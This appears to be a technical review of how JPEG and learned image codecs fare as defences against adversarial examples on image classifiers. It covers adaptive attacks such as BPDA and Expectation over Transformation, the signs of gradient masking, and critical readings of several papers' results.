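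Bugs are much easier to remove. Crawford and colleagues built perturbations designed not to fool the other copies, then applied small random crops, rotations and colour changes. About 86% of the images regained their original label, compared with 4.5% for ordinary PGD perturbations at 16/255. Light processing can therefore look effective against weak attacks and fail against strong ones, and the attacker's spare strength is not the only reason.

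### Why a size attack is easier to undo

The argument about shared directions is weaker for size attacks. Zhang and colleagues' maps suggest that these attacks mostly alter the background, on which the label depends little, so a denoiser can smooth a patch of sky without removing the patterns that identify a bird.

Partial removal also helps more against attacks on file size than against attacks on the label. A label stays wrong until the remaining perturbation is too small to push the image across the decision boundary, but the file size falls gradually as the perturbation shrinks. In Zhang and colleagues' measurements, a size attack added 6.53 KB at 8/255 and 4.49 KB at 4/255, so halving the perturbation should remove nearly a third of the extra data. By contrast, halving an FGSM perturbation at 8/255 restored almost no labels.

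The separation is still incomplete, because the entropy model also assigns bits to real texture, and the total variation denoiser lowered accuracy slightly at small budgets. Zhang and colleagues used a regional attack to try to put the extra bits on the object instead, but the denoiser removed about as much data as it did for the ordinary attack.

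## Attacks designed around the defence

An attacker who has a copy of a defence can run it at every step and look for a perturbation that still works afterwards, unlike in the adaptive attacks of Zhang and colleagues. PGD cannot do this directly when the defence rounds its values, because it needs a gradient to follow and rounding removes it. Researchers found ways around this problem in 2017 and 2018, and their methods are now the standard tests for defences that clean the image.

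### Rounding hides the slope

In the earlier example, the JPEG coefficient of 37 with a step size of 16 decodes to 32, as does every other value between 24 and 40. A small change to the coefficient therefore has no effect on the decoded picture or the classifier's loss. This makes the gradient zero, and because PGD uses the sign of the gradient to choose each step, it does not move from its starting point.

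But an attacker who raises the coefficient by 4 makes it decode to 48, and enough such jumps can change the label. The perturbation that fools the classifier still exists, but rounding makes it harder to find through the simplest form of gradient masking. The loss is constant between jumps, so its gradient there is zero and doesn't show the attacker which way to change the coefficient.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can spoil the attacker's gradients. Rounding and similar operations make them zero or wrong. Random defences make them change from one run to the next. Defences that repeat a computation many times can make them vanish or explode. The researchers examined nine defences from one machine learning conference whose designers claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven depended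 on spoiled gradients, and new attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh in part.

### A smooth version of JPEG

One remedy is to replace rounding with a similar function that has a slope. Shin and Song (2017), in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, used

$$\lfloor x \rceil_{\text{approx}} = \lfloor x \rceil + (x - \lfloor x \rceil)^3$$

where x is the coefficient divided by its step size and ⌊x⌉ is the nearest whole number. The result is never more than 0.125 away from true rounding. For the coefficient of 37, x is 2.31 and the formula gives 2.03 instead of 2. Its slope there is 0.29, and for a coefficient of 39 it is 0.57. The gradient is thus largest for coefficients close to a rounding boundary, where a small push has the most effect.

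JPEG's other lossy and lossless steps up to that point are sums and averages, so gradients pass through them without trouble. Shin and Song attacked a ResNet-50 through this smooth JPEG, using ten steps of iterative FGSM, and then tested the images on real JPEG compression. These are the accuracies on 1,000 ImageNet images at 3/255:

| What the attack takes into account | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
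|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 70.7% | 66.3% | 64.7% | 60.2% |
| The classifier alone | 0.2% | 9.5% | 30.4% | 44.2% |
| JPEG at quality 50 | 23.3% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 45.9% |
| No JPEG and all three qualities | 1.0% | 1.1% | 4.6% | 10.6% |

JPEG compression at quality 50 seemed to preserve nearly half of the correct labels when the attacker ignored the compression, but almost none when the attacker accounted for it. The attack designed for quality 50 worked poorly at quality 25, but the last row shows that keeping the quality setting secret gives little protection. Shin and Song added up the gradients for four versions of the pipeline, giving more weight to the versions that the image fooled least, and the resulting images worked against all four. This result counts against Das and colleagues' proposal to defend against attackers by switching between qualities.

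They also tried the harder task of producing one particular wrong label. At 7/255 against quality 25, the attack on the classifier alone succeeded on 0.1% of the images, and the combined attack succeeded on 69.1%.

### Borrowed gradients

Shin and Song's attack requires someone to write a smooth version of the defence. Athalye and colleagues found that a much cruder substitute often suffices. Their method, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), runs the real defence to see what the classifier receives, and uses the substitute only to compute the gradient. In the simplest case the substitute is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged:

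$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z = g(x)}$$

The attacker cleans the current image with the defence g to get z, computes the gradient of the classifier f's loss with respect to z, and uses that gradient to update the original pixels. Using the gradient at z in place of the gradient at the original image is a reasonable approximation because the defence has to return roughly the image it received.

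The coefficient of 37 shows why this works despite rounding. Suppose the classifier's loss would rise if the decoded value, 32, were higher. The attacker raises the coefficient to 38. It still decodes to 32, so the loss gradient for this part of the picture is much the same as before, and the attacker goes on to 39 and 40. Past 40, the decoded value jumps to 48. The earlier steps have no effect on the decoded value individually, but they add up because they all go in the same direction.

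BPDA usually needs more steps than an attack with exact gradients. Running the real defence in the forward pass also matters. When Athalye and colleagues used a substitute in both the forward and backward passes, some attacks failed and others became many times weaker. Shin and Song's attack worked with a substitute in both passes, presumably because the substitute followed JPEG so closely.

Random defences need a further tool, Expectation over Transformation (EoT). The attacker raises the average loss over the defence's random choices:

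$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[f(t(x))\right] = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\nabla_x f(t(x))\right]$$

T is the distribution from which the defence draws its transformation t. In practice, the attacker runs the defence several times at each step and averages the gradients. Parts of the gradient that depend on a single draw tend to cancel, and what remains should work against most draws. The attacker needs to know how the defence makes its random choices, but not which choices it will make for a given image.

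Athalye and colleagues used EoT and BPDA to attack the input transformations of Guo and colleagues. EoT alone was enough against random cropping, and BPDA with the identity function was enough against JPEG and coarser pixel values. Image quilting and total variation with dropped pixels are both random and hard to differentiate, so attacking them required BPDA and EoT together. The strongest of the defences had kept more than 60% accuracy against attacks that were not designed around them. The new attacks reduced accuracy to 0% and could produce any chosen label every time. Their perturbations had about 1% of the image's Euclidean length, compared with an average of 6% in Guo and colleagues' own tests.

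Another defence resized and padded each image at random. EoT lowered its accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, although the defence's designers had dismissed an attack over all the possible choices of size and padding as "computationally impossible".

Other groups have since obtained similar results. Zhang and Gao found that total variation left accuracy at 0% under BPDA. In Liu and colleagues' tests of Feature Distillation, total variation and quilting offered no protection, and ordinary JPEG at quality 75 left accuracy at 0%.

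Attackers don't need a differentiable substitute for some trained denoisers. The guided denoiser of Liao and colleagues is an ordinary neural network with usable gradients, so Athalye and Carlini ran unmodified PGD through the denoiser and classifier together. They could produce any label they chose for every image.

### SHIELD and ComDefend

SHIELD compresses each block of an image at a randomly chosen quality, then classifies the image by a vote of four networks. Its designers had not tested these defences against an attacker who knew about them. Five of the designers did so a year later in *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (Cornelius, Das and colleagues, 2019), working with a colleague who found new problems.

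They used Shin and Song's smooth JPEG and replaced the vote with an average of the networks' scores, since a vote count has no gradient either. For the random blocks they didn't imitate the blocks at all. They compressed the whole image at each of the four qualities, showed every version to every network and averaged the 16 results. The attack was PGD with 20 steps at 16/255, aimed at the label that the network considered least likely:

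| What the attacker has | SHIELD's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 63.3% |
| The type of network, but no knowledge of the defence | 38.1% |
| Full knowledge of the defence, but only self-trained networks | 21.4% |
| Full knowledge and one of the four networks | 20.3% |
| Full knowledge and all four networks | 1.7% |

An attacker with full access also obtained the chosen label for 64.3% of the images. Secrecy helps in the middle rows, where attackers lowered accuracy but had little control over the result. Attackers who had only networks they had trained themselves never obtained their chosen label.

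Cornelius and colleagues suspected that the four networks were too alike because the designers had retrained all of them from one original. They trained four new ones from scratch, which reduced the average similarity of the weights from 0.64 to 0.42. The attacker's success at forcing a chosen label fell to 48.9%, but accuracy was still only 2.2%.

The appraisal also found a mistake in SHIELD's original evaluation. The code cropped every test image to its centre, and the attacks hadn't allowed for cropping. When Cornelius turned the cropping off, images that had failed against the published code became adversarial again. Cropping contributed significantly to the robustness reported in the original paper, so part of the apparent effect of JPEG came from a crop that nobody had meant to test.

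The best documented adaptive test of ComDefend is in *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020). The attacker can submit images and see the resulting labels. The attacker labels a set of training images this way, trains a copy of the defended classifier on them, and computes the perturbations on the copy. Because the attack uses no gradients from the defended classifier, masking them does not help.

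On CIFAR-10, ComDefend did about as well as a network with no defence, and sometimes slightly worse. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains small grey pictures of clothing, it raised accuracy by 8.84 points on average. Mahmood and colleagues suggest this gain may come only from the added layers, which make the whole system harder to copy. If so, a deeper classifier might do as well. Feature Distillation raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 13.8 points against the attacker with all the training data, but by little or nothing in the other cases.

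*Delving into Deep Image Prior for Adversarial Defense* (2021) compares ComDefend with other defences under BPDA at budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and remarks that ComDefend's designers had not prepared it for such attacks. BPDA would be a natural attack on ComDefend because the defence uses rounding to produce its twelve bits per pixel, and its output closely resembles its input.

### The Hyperprior codec

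Räber and colleagues give an unusually clear example of masking in *Keep It Real*. They placed a learned codec with a hyperprior in front of a ResNet-50 and attacked the pair in several ways. All of these results are for a budget of 4/255:

| Attack | Where the gradient comes from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.73% |
| Black-box PGD | The classifier, with no codec | 48.76% |
| White-box PGD | The codec and the classifier | 78.84% |
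| BPDA with the identity | The classifier, at the codec's output | 10.94% |
| BPDA with a trained U-Net | The U-Net and the classifier | 0.98% |

With the codec in place, accuracy under white-box PGD was 0.1 points higher than with no attack, which on its own would suggest a perfect defence. But an attack made without any knowledge of the codec did far more damage. A white-box attack that was working properly would do at least as much damage, because an attacker who knows about the codec can still use the simpler attack.

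The U-Net in the last row is a small network that Räber and colleagues trained to imitate the codec. They trained it on pairs of images and codec reconstructions, sometimes with noise added to the image, to minimise the absolute difference between its output and the reconstruction. The attack ran the real codec forwards and took gradients from the U-Net. A grey-box attacker could do this, since training the U-Net requires only the codec's inputs and outputs.

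The comparison is not quite even, because PGD and BPDA with the identity ran for 10 steps and the U-Net attack ran for 100. The number of steps can't explain the white-box result, because Räber and colleagues also ran white-box PGD for 400 steps on 5,000 images and accuracy was still 78.92%. But it could explain some of the difference between the two forms of BPDA. At 8/255, BPDA with the identity already brought accuracy down to 3.18%.

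To confirm the diagnosis, they replaced the codec's gradients with a random vector and ran the 400-step attack again:

| Gradient | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed through the codec | 79.06% | 78.92% | 79.18% | 77.84% |
| Random | 79.10% | 79.22% | 78.74% | 76.58% |

The gradient through the codec helped the attacker no more than random numbers did, and at 16/255 the random numbers did slightly more damage. Räber and colleagues don't say which part of the codec causes this. Ordinary rounding would produce this result, because PGD would never leave its random starting point.

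The codec's small effect on clean accuracy is another reason to distrust the 78.84%. In a separate test in the same paper, the classifier reached 80.64% without a codec. A codec that lowers clean accuracy by about two points must keep nearly everything the classifier uses, and the earlier evidence on fragile features suggests that it would also keep much of a perturbation.

JPEG gave more typical results in these experiments. When Shin and Song's smooth version of JPEG supplied the gradients, 10 steps at 4/255 lowered accuracy to 8.72%, and 400 steps lowered it to 0.26%. A 10-step test can therefore make a defence look stronger than it is, even when the gradients are sound. Codecs that restore realistic detail held up better under the same tests.

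### Compressing the image fifty times

Masking can also come from repetition. Earlier work from the same group had suggested that compressing and decompressing an image many times makes for a stronger defence. In *Keep It Real*, the group attacked repeated JPEG compression at 8/255 and varied the number of compressions in the defence and in the attacker's calculation separately:

| Compressions in the defence | Compressions in the attack | Accuracy |
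|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 67.9% |
| 50 | 10 | 58.8% |
| 50 | 5 | 43.6% |
| 50 | 1 | 7.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 25 | 68.1% |
| 0 | 25 | 78.9% |

An attacker who computes gradients through all 50 compressions has almost no success, but one who treats them as a single compression breaks the defence. In the last row, the attack failed even with no defence, because computing gradients through 25 compressions had ruined the perturbation before it reached the classifier.

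Shin and Song's formula may explain this. After one compression, the coefficients lie close to whole multiples of their step sizes, where the smooth function is almost flat. PGD discards the gradient's overall size, so uniform shrinkage would do no harm, but this shrinkage is very uneven. Through one compression, a coefficient of 2.45 steps has about twice the slope of one at 2.31, and through two it has about 18 times the slope. The sign of the gradient soon depends only on the few coefficients that started nearest a boundary.

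### What a failed attack proves

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a defender suspect masked gradients:

- A single-step attack does more damage than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on its budget doesn't succeed every time.
- Random guessing within the budget finds adversarial images that the gradient attack missed.
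- A larger budget doesn't help the attacker.

The third follows because an attacker who could change the picture without limit could replace it with another one. The second and the fifth are clearest in the Hyperprior codec.

Many researchers have since taken the absence of the listed signs as proof that a defence is sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs don't cover every kind of masking, as Athalye and colleagues had already said. Räber and colleagues also reason from a missing sign when they argue that a defence which fails at large budgets probably has unmasked gradients at small ones. Failure at large budgets is some evidence of this, but an attack using poor gradients may succeed there and still miss adversarial examples that exist at 2/255 or 4/255.

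An attack can also fail because its substitute imitates the defence poorly. Räber and colleagues trained a U-Net to imitate a diffusion purifier and used it for BPDA at 8/255. Accuracy was 68.0% before the attack and 69.0% after it, which made the defence look robust. The purifier's output for the same image varies randomly, and the U-Net apparently couldn't capture that variation. The researchers then differentiated through a shorter version of the purifier itself and averaged over its random choices. They tested this attack on 64 images that the system initially classified correctly. Over the second half of the 100 steps, an average of 28.1% were still classified correctly at each step, and by the end only 14.1% had never been misclassified.

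By 2020 most designers of defences were running their own adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen defences that had been tested this way and got past all of them. No single method would have worked on all thirteen, and the researchers conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. BPDA and EoT are therefore the least a tester should try, because a defence that survives them has withstood only two known attacks.

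### An attacker who acts after compression

In all these attacks the codec runs after the attacker has finished. A picture may also pass through a codec first, on a phone or a social media site, and reach the attacker later, when the codec can no longer remove anything. (An attacker at this point can't run a size attack, because the bits have already gone out.)

In *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction*, Evans, Jandu and colleagues (2026) argue that compression strengthens an attack added after it. The classifier receives C(x) + η, where C(x) is the decoded picture and η is the perturbation. The attacker computes gradients at the decoded picture, so they don't have to pass through the rounding step in compression. Evans and colleagues say that compression brings the picture closer to the boundary between classes, so a smaller perturbation is enough to cross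 it.

Their main experiment compares the two orders on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18:

| Treatment | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 79.26% |
| FGSM | 23.38% |
| FGSM, then JPEG | 45.86% |
| JPEG, then FGSM | 8.46% |

Compressing the image after the attack nearly doubled accuracy, which is consistent with the early JPEG tests, where the attacker also ignored the codec. The last row is surprising because an attack on compressed images left 8.5% accuracy, compared with 23.4% for the same attack on original images.

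It is doubtful that this was the same attack. The text gives the budget for the 23.4% as 0.03, or about 8/255, but the paper's main table for CIFAR-100 lists 10.03% for FGSM at that budget. The 8.46% has an even less certain origin. The list of default settings implies a budget of 0.02, the text compares it with an attack at 0.03, and a later table puts it at 0.06. That later table is the only one to vary the budget for both attacks side by side:

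| Budget ε | FGSM on original images | FGSM on compressed images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 42.1% | 38.2% | 3.9 points |
| 0.04 | 22.8% | 19.5% | 3.3 points |
| 0.06 | 10.0% | 8.5% | 1.6 points |
| 0.08 | 4.5% | 3.8% | 0.7 points |

If these figures are right, the headline 15-point gap is between an attack with a budget of a little under 0.04 and one at 0.06, and most of it disappears once the budgets match. Evans and colleagues write that the difference grows with the budget, but in their table it shrinks.

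The PGD results provide no clearer support. In the main CIFAR-100 table, PGD left the ResNet-18 with 0.01% accuracy on original images and 4.73% on compressed ones, so compression seems to have weakened the attack. A ResNet-50 had 0.12% accuracy on original images and 8.91% on compressed ones.

### Accuracy that compression removes by itself

Even a matched comparison would mix the attack's effect with existing errors, because compressed images that get the wrong label before any attack still count as successes for the attack. Evans and colleagues say that JPEG alone moderately lowers accuracy on CIFAR-100. A loss of four points could account for every difference in the table above.

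On ImageNet they do give the figures for JPEG alone:

| Classifier | Clean | JPEG alone | FGSM | JPEG, then FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 67.3% | 54.7% | 15.5% | 1.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.1% | 66.3% | 52.5% | 32.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.0% | 70.7% | 46.8% | 33.5% |
| ViT-L/16 | 78.8% | 68.7% | 48.2% | 33.6% |

JPEG compression alone lowered accuracy by 9 to 14 points, and accuracy under attack was 13 to 20 points lower on compressed images than on originals. The first loss is about 70% of the second for three of the classifiers and 90% for the ResNet-18. Subtracting one from the other overstates how much of the second loss compression alone explains, because FGSM would have caused some of the same errors on the original images. Under FGSM, the ResNet-50 kept about 65% of its accuracy on original images and 49% of its accuracy on compressed ones, so compression may still amplify the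 attack somewhat.

The settings make even that hard to judge. The paper's list of defaults gives FGSM a budget of 0.01 on original images and 0.02 on compressed ones, which would favour the attack after compression. JPEG alone ran at quality 25 and JPEG before the attack at quality 55, so the middle column probably overstates the damage from compression in the combined attack. The reported distortion is also too large for the listed budget of 0.01, which would keep PSNR at 40 dB or above. The FGSM images have a PSNR of about 14.5 dB, which corresponds to a typical change of 48/255.

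The best evidence for amplification comes from six classifiers that their developers had hardened against attacks. Evans and colleagues state one attack budget, 8/255, for the whole comparison. Accuracy was 7 to 9 percentage points lower on compressed CIFAR-100 images than on originals under FGSM, and 4 to 8 points lower under PGD. But their table doesn't give accuracy on compressed images without an attack, so the classifiers may simply be worse at recognising compressed images.

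### A bound that points the other way

Evans and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. Let m be the margin, the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other. Let r be the robust radius, the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the label. The Lipschitz constants L<sub>f</sub> and L<sub>C</sub> say how far the classifier and the codec can stretch a small change at most. The paper's proposition is

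$$r(x) \leq \frac{m(C(x))}{L_f L_C}$$

If compression shrinks the margin, the right-hand side shrinks, and the radius would have to shrink with it.

The reasoning in fact yields the opposite inequality. A perturbation of length ‖δ‖ can change the scores by *at most* L<sub>f</sub>L<sub>C</sub>‖δ‖. Take a margin of 2 and a product of constants of 10, with L<sub>f</sub> measuring changes in the margin itself. No perturbation shorter than 0.2 can then change the label. A longer one might, or it might take a perturbation of length 5, if the classifier happens to be far less sensitive than the constants allow. So the radius is at least 0.2:

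$$r(x) \geq \frac{m(C(x))}{L_f L_C}$$

A smaller margin weakens this guarantee but doesn't show that any shorter perturbation works. The proof sketch wrongly assumes that the label changes as soon as the *largest possible* change in the scores exceeds the margin.

JPEG doesn't meet the proposition's conditions. While the original coefficient varies between 24 and 40, the decoded one stays the same, so the codec's constant is zero there and the fraction is infinite. At 40, a minute change makes the decoded coefficient jump by 16, which no finite constant can bound. The proposition also applies to perturbations added before compression, whereas this attack adds them afterwards.

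The same mismatch affects the measurements of the space around each image. Evans and colleagues took 100 images that the classifier labelled correctly, sampled a grid of points near each one and counted how many kept the correct label. Both this share and the average margin fell as JPEG quality fell from 95 to 10. But they compressed each point after moving it, as a compression defence does. An image that compression alone causes to be mislabelled therefore also lowers the count, however far it lies from the next boundary.

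A cleaner experiment would keep only images that the classifier labels correctly both before and after compression, and find the smallest successful perturbation for each image's original and compressed versions. It could also compress the image again after the attack, as the two-pass version of Feature Distillation does, and let the attacker take that second compression into account.

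## Learned codecs that restore realistic detail

An attacker who accounts for JPEG can reduce its protection to almost nothing. Codecs built from neural networks sometimes resist such attacks better. In *Keep It Real*, Räber and colleagues argue that the ones that fill in realistic detail when they rebuild the picture are the hardest to attack.

To clean an image, a learned codec first passes it through an encoder network, which turns the pixels into a latent, a small grid with many numbers at each position. A quantiser rounds those numbers, and a decoder network generates a full-size image from them. The classifier receives only this image, so a perturbation too weak to change any rounded number disappears, as it does with JPEG. A JPEG coefficient always stands for the same wave pattern, but the decoder has learned from photographs what to draw for each combination of latent values. If the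 encoder has discarded the leaves of a tree, the decoder can draw a green blur or made-up leaves.

### Distortion and realism

Distortion measures how far each reconstruction is from its own original:

$$\mathcal{D} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,\hat{x})}\left[\Delta(x,\hat{x})\right]$$

Here x is the original, x̂ is the reconstruction and Δ is a measure of difference such as the squared error. Realism compares two whole populations of pictures instead:

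$$\mathcal{R} = -d\left(p_{\hat{X}},\, p_X\right)$$

p<sub>X</sub> is the distribution of natural images, and p<sub>X̂</sub> is the distribution of reconstructions. The divergence d is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Realism is −d, so its maximum is 0. A codec that replaced every photograph with a sharp photograph of an unrelated scene could have perfect realism and very high distortion.

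Once the encoder has discarded information, minimising error conflicts with producing realistic detail. Suppose the latent records only that a patch shows gravel, in which each pixel is equally likely to be 100 or 140. A decoder that minimises squared error outputs 120 for every pixel. Each pixel is off by 20, giving a squared error of 400, and the patch looks like smooth concrete. A decoder that scatters 100s and 140s over the patch produces something like gravel, but half its pixels are off by 40, so its squared error averages 800. Räber and colleagues cite a proof by Blau and Michaeli that this trade-off exists for any distortion measure.

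A codec's training loss can include both goals, along with the number of bits:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rate}} + \lambda \mathcal{D} - \beta \mathcal{R}$$

The first term is the estimated length of the bit string, and λ and β are weights. A larger β penalises unrealistic reconstructions more heavily. Nobody can compute the divergence exactly for photographs, so HiFiC, a codec trained for realism, uses a generative adversarial network, in which a second network scores how real the reconstructions look.

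ELIC is a codec trained only for low distortion. MRIC and CRDR have an adjustable setting, β, that lets the same trained network produce either a faithful but blurry picture or a sharp one with invented detail. MRIC does this at a fixed bit rate, while CRDR also lets the user choose the rate. An experimenter can therefore change the realism without changing the rest of the codec.

### JPEG, ELIC and HiFiC on ten easy classes

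Before they studied realism, Räber and colleagues compared three codecs in *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, published in April 2025. They used Imagenette, a part of ImageNet with ten classes that are easy to tell apart, and attacked two classifiers with ten steps of iterative FGSM. Without an attack, accuracy was between 98% and 100% with every codec. At 8/255 it was:

| Codec | ResNet-50, codec ignored | ResNet-50, gradients through codec | Vision transformer, codec ignored | Vision transformer, gradients through codec |
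|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | – | 1% | – |
| JPEG, quality 25 | 98% | 21% | 56% | 4% |
| ELIC | 98% | 29% | 97% | 20% |
| HiFiC | 96% | 20% | 98% | 8% |

The learned codecs seem to protect the vision transformer far better than JPEG against an attacker who ignores the codec, mostly because they compressed the images harder. In the same test, JPEG at quality 10 kept 92.5% of the transformer's labels correct, while ELIC at its highest quality kept only 21%. The learned codecs' advantage is that they can discard much more of the image before accuracy on clean images drops.

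Stronger compression did little against attackers who computed gradients through the codec. At every quality setting, the transformer's accuracy at 8/255 was at most 5% with JPEG, 8% with HiFiC and 24% with ELIC. Knowing the codec also helps attackers outside image classification. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that read web-shop pages, and an attack computed through JPEG at quality 60 lowered accuracy from 40% to 8%.

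These results count against realism as an explanation. ELIC did better than HiFiC at every attack budget when iterative FGSM or PGD went through the codec, although the two settings in the table use almost the same number of bits.

Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, with perturbations of Euclidean length up to 8, a ResNet-50 kept 87% accuracy behind HiFiC and 43% behind ELIC. But the attack was too weak for this comparison to be reliable. When lengths up to 16 were allowed, accuracy behind HiFiC was still 60%, whereas PGD at 8/255 had reduced it to 22% with perturbations no longer than about 12. Carlini and Wagner's attack must therefore have missed many effective perturbations within the allowed length.

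### Turning realism up and down

*Keep It Real* appeared in August 2025, and Räber and colleagues revised it that November. The revised paper moves to all 1,000 ImageNet classes and includes a test of CRDR at its lowest and highest realism, with up to 400 steps of white-box PGD on 5,000 images. The classifier was a ResNet-50. Its clean accuracy was 46.14% with the low-realism setting and 62.02% with the high one. Under attack it was:

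| PGD steps | Low realism, 4/255 | High realism, 4/255 | Low realism, 16/255 | High realism, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% | 3.84% | 13.86% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% | 0.70% | 4.06% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% | 0.38% | 2.54% |
| 200 | 7.70% | 19.94% | 0.28% | 1.84% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% | 0.26% | 1.30% |

High realism gave higher accuracy than low realism at every attack budget and number of steps, although hardly any protection remained at 16/255. At 4/255, both settings appeared about twice as robust under the short attack as under the long one. Low-realism accuracy had stopped falling by 200 steps, but high-realism accuracy was still falling slowly, so a longer attack might narrow the gap slightly.

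MRIC showed the same ordering in a less demanding test. After a ten-step attack at 4/255, accuracy was 26.68% at low realism and 39.00% at high realism. Räber and colleagues also varied realism and distortion in smaller increments. More realism always helped, but an intermediate level of distortion worked best, because too little preserves the perturbation and too much destroys the object. The best level of distortion rose with realism, presumably because a realistic decoder hides some of the damage from heavy compression.

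### Whether realism causes the gain

High realism also raised CRDR's clean accuracy by 16 percentage points, which could account for some of its higher accuracy under attack. Dividing by clean accuracy corrects for this. After 400 steps at 4/255, the ResNet-50 kept 17% of its clean accuracy at low realism and 31% at high realism. At 2/255, it kept 42% and 60%. The difference in clean accuracy therefore does not fully explain the gap.

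The division does not correct for the margin by which the classifier recognised the images. Without a codec, the classifier had about 80% clean accuracy, so the low-realism pictures must look very different from its training images. Many of those it still classified correctly probably had a small margin, which a small perturbation can overcome. Realistic pictures resemble the training images, so the classifier should recognise them by a wider margin. In that case, realism helps by undoing damage that the codec caused, and it need not remove any more of the perturbation.

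Räber and colleagues propose that realism helps both by keeping the picture within the range of images the classifier was trained on and by covering up the adversarial noise with invented detail. Their experiment cannot separate these explanations. Retraining the classifier on low-realism reconstructions would help, since that would remove most of the mismatch with its training images and leave invented detail as the main difference between low- and high-realism images.

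ELIC and HiFiC offer a rough version of this comparison, because their clean accuracies with the ResNet-50 are close, at 60.0% and 61.5%. For each codec and budget, the table gives accuracy under the most damaging attack that Räber and colleagues tried:

| Classifier and codec | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ELIC | 16.43% | 4.98% | 0.34% |
| ResNet-50, HiFiC | 11.83% | 6.65% | 1.80% |
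| Vision transformer, ELIC | 14.12% | 2.38% | 0.10% |
| Vision transformer, HiFiC | 10.06% | 2.64% | 0.16% |

ELIC, the codec without realism, is ahead at 4/255 with both classifiers. HiFiC leads at the larger budgets, but by less than two points. These results contradict the paper's statement that JPEG and ELIC consistently do worse than high-realism codecs. The advantage of realism mostly disappears when clean accuracy is equal, which fits the idea that clean accuracy explains much of the CRDR result.

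The comparison is also limited because ELIC and HiFiC differ in architecture as well as realism, and neither was tested against the 400-step attack. HiFiC's lead with the ResNet-50 at 8/255 depends on a 100-step attack with a U-Net substitute, which worked unusually well against ELIC. Under ten steps of ordinary white-box PGD, ELIC led in that setting too, with 9.01% to HiFiC's 6.65%. A realistic version of ELIC exists, but its trained weights are not public.

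Räber and colleagues also treat HiFiC as the realistic counterpart of the Hyperprior codec, which kept only 0.98% at 4/255. That comparison is weak evidence about realism, because the Hyperprior codec evidently compressed much more lightly than HiFiC.

### Masked gradients in the realistic codecs

Realism could also make a codec look robust by giving the attacker worse gradients. To check this, Räber and colleagues measured how much the loss varies around an attacked image. The standard deviation was 0.054 for the classifier alone, 0.334 with low-realism CRDR and 0.316 with high-realism CRDR. The codec therefore made the loss surface about six times as rough at both settings, and higher realism did not add to the roughness.

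Another of their attacks, which used gradients from one realism setting against another, does suggest a small effect. Low-realism CRDR was most vulnerable to its own gradients, as expected of a codec with little masking. High-realism CRDR was more vulnerable to gradients from a less realistic setting, which lowered its accuracy at 8/255 to 21.2%, compared with 24.3% for its own. Its own gradients must therefore have been somewhat misleading. Running the attack for 400 steps with the codec's own gradients had a much larger effect, lowering accuracy to 6.5%.

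The number of steps also explains a result that Räber and colleagues attribute to masking. At 16/255, the U-Net attack left high-realism CRDR with 7.98% and white-box PGD left it with 13.93%, but the U-Net attack ran for 100 steps and PGD for ten. With 100 steps, PGD left it with 2.54%.

Tests that use BPDA with the identity function overstate the robustness of realistic codecs, because the identity is a poor substitute for a codec that redraws texture. At 4/255, that attack left accuracy at 18.7% with JPEG, 44.7% with HiFiC and 56.4% with high-realism CRDR. White-box PGD with the same number of steps lowered accuracy to 11.8% with HiFiC and 35.9% with CRDR.

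Invented detail does not stop the attacker either. These codecs are deterministic, so the same input always produces the same invented detail, and the attacker can compute in advance how a perturbation will change it. In the examples from *Keep It Real*, successful perturbations against CRDR followed the edges of objects instead of covering the picture evenly. Against the high-realism setting, the attack also altered the texture that the decoder generated, and the result still looked natural.

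This is a problem for the paper's suggestion that a codec with perfect realism would be an ideal defence. Every output of such a codec would look like a natural image, but it could show the wrong thing. Liu and Wei found this weakness in diffusion models, which largely preserve changes that turn one natural-looking image into another. Räber and colleagues also put CRDR in front of eleven adversarially trained classifiers, and all eleven became less accurate under attack, although that may be because CRDR discards features they rely on.

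### The dispute over repeated compression

*Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* recommends compressing and decompressing an image several times in a row. Räber and colleagues attacked the ResNet-50 on Imagenette with gradients through every pass. Accuracy at 8/255 rose steadily:

| Passes | JPEG | ELIC | HiFiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.1% | 11.0% | 16.2% |
| 3 | 75.4% | 15.5% | 21.1% |
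| 5 | 92.7% | 23.1% | 28.4% |
| 7 | 96.1% | 41.0% | 38.5% |

The learned codecs start lower than in the earlier comparison because these runs seem to have used milder compression. At stronger settings, after three passes, ELIC had added black and red blotches to the pictures, and HiFiC at its lowest quality had lost most of the colour. JPEG pictures were blurred but recognisable, and clean accuracy stayed above 99% even after 50 passes.

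The JPEG results already showed one of the usual signs of masked gradients. After 50 passes, accuracy was 99% at both 8/255 and 16/255, so doubling the budget didn't help the attacker.

The same four researchers confirmed this a few months later in *Keep It Real*, using the attack that treats 50 JPEG compressions as one. In 2023, Ferrari and colleagues had published similar evidence against repeating plain JPEG.

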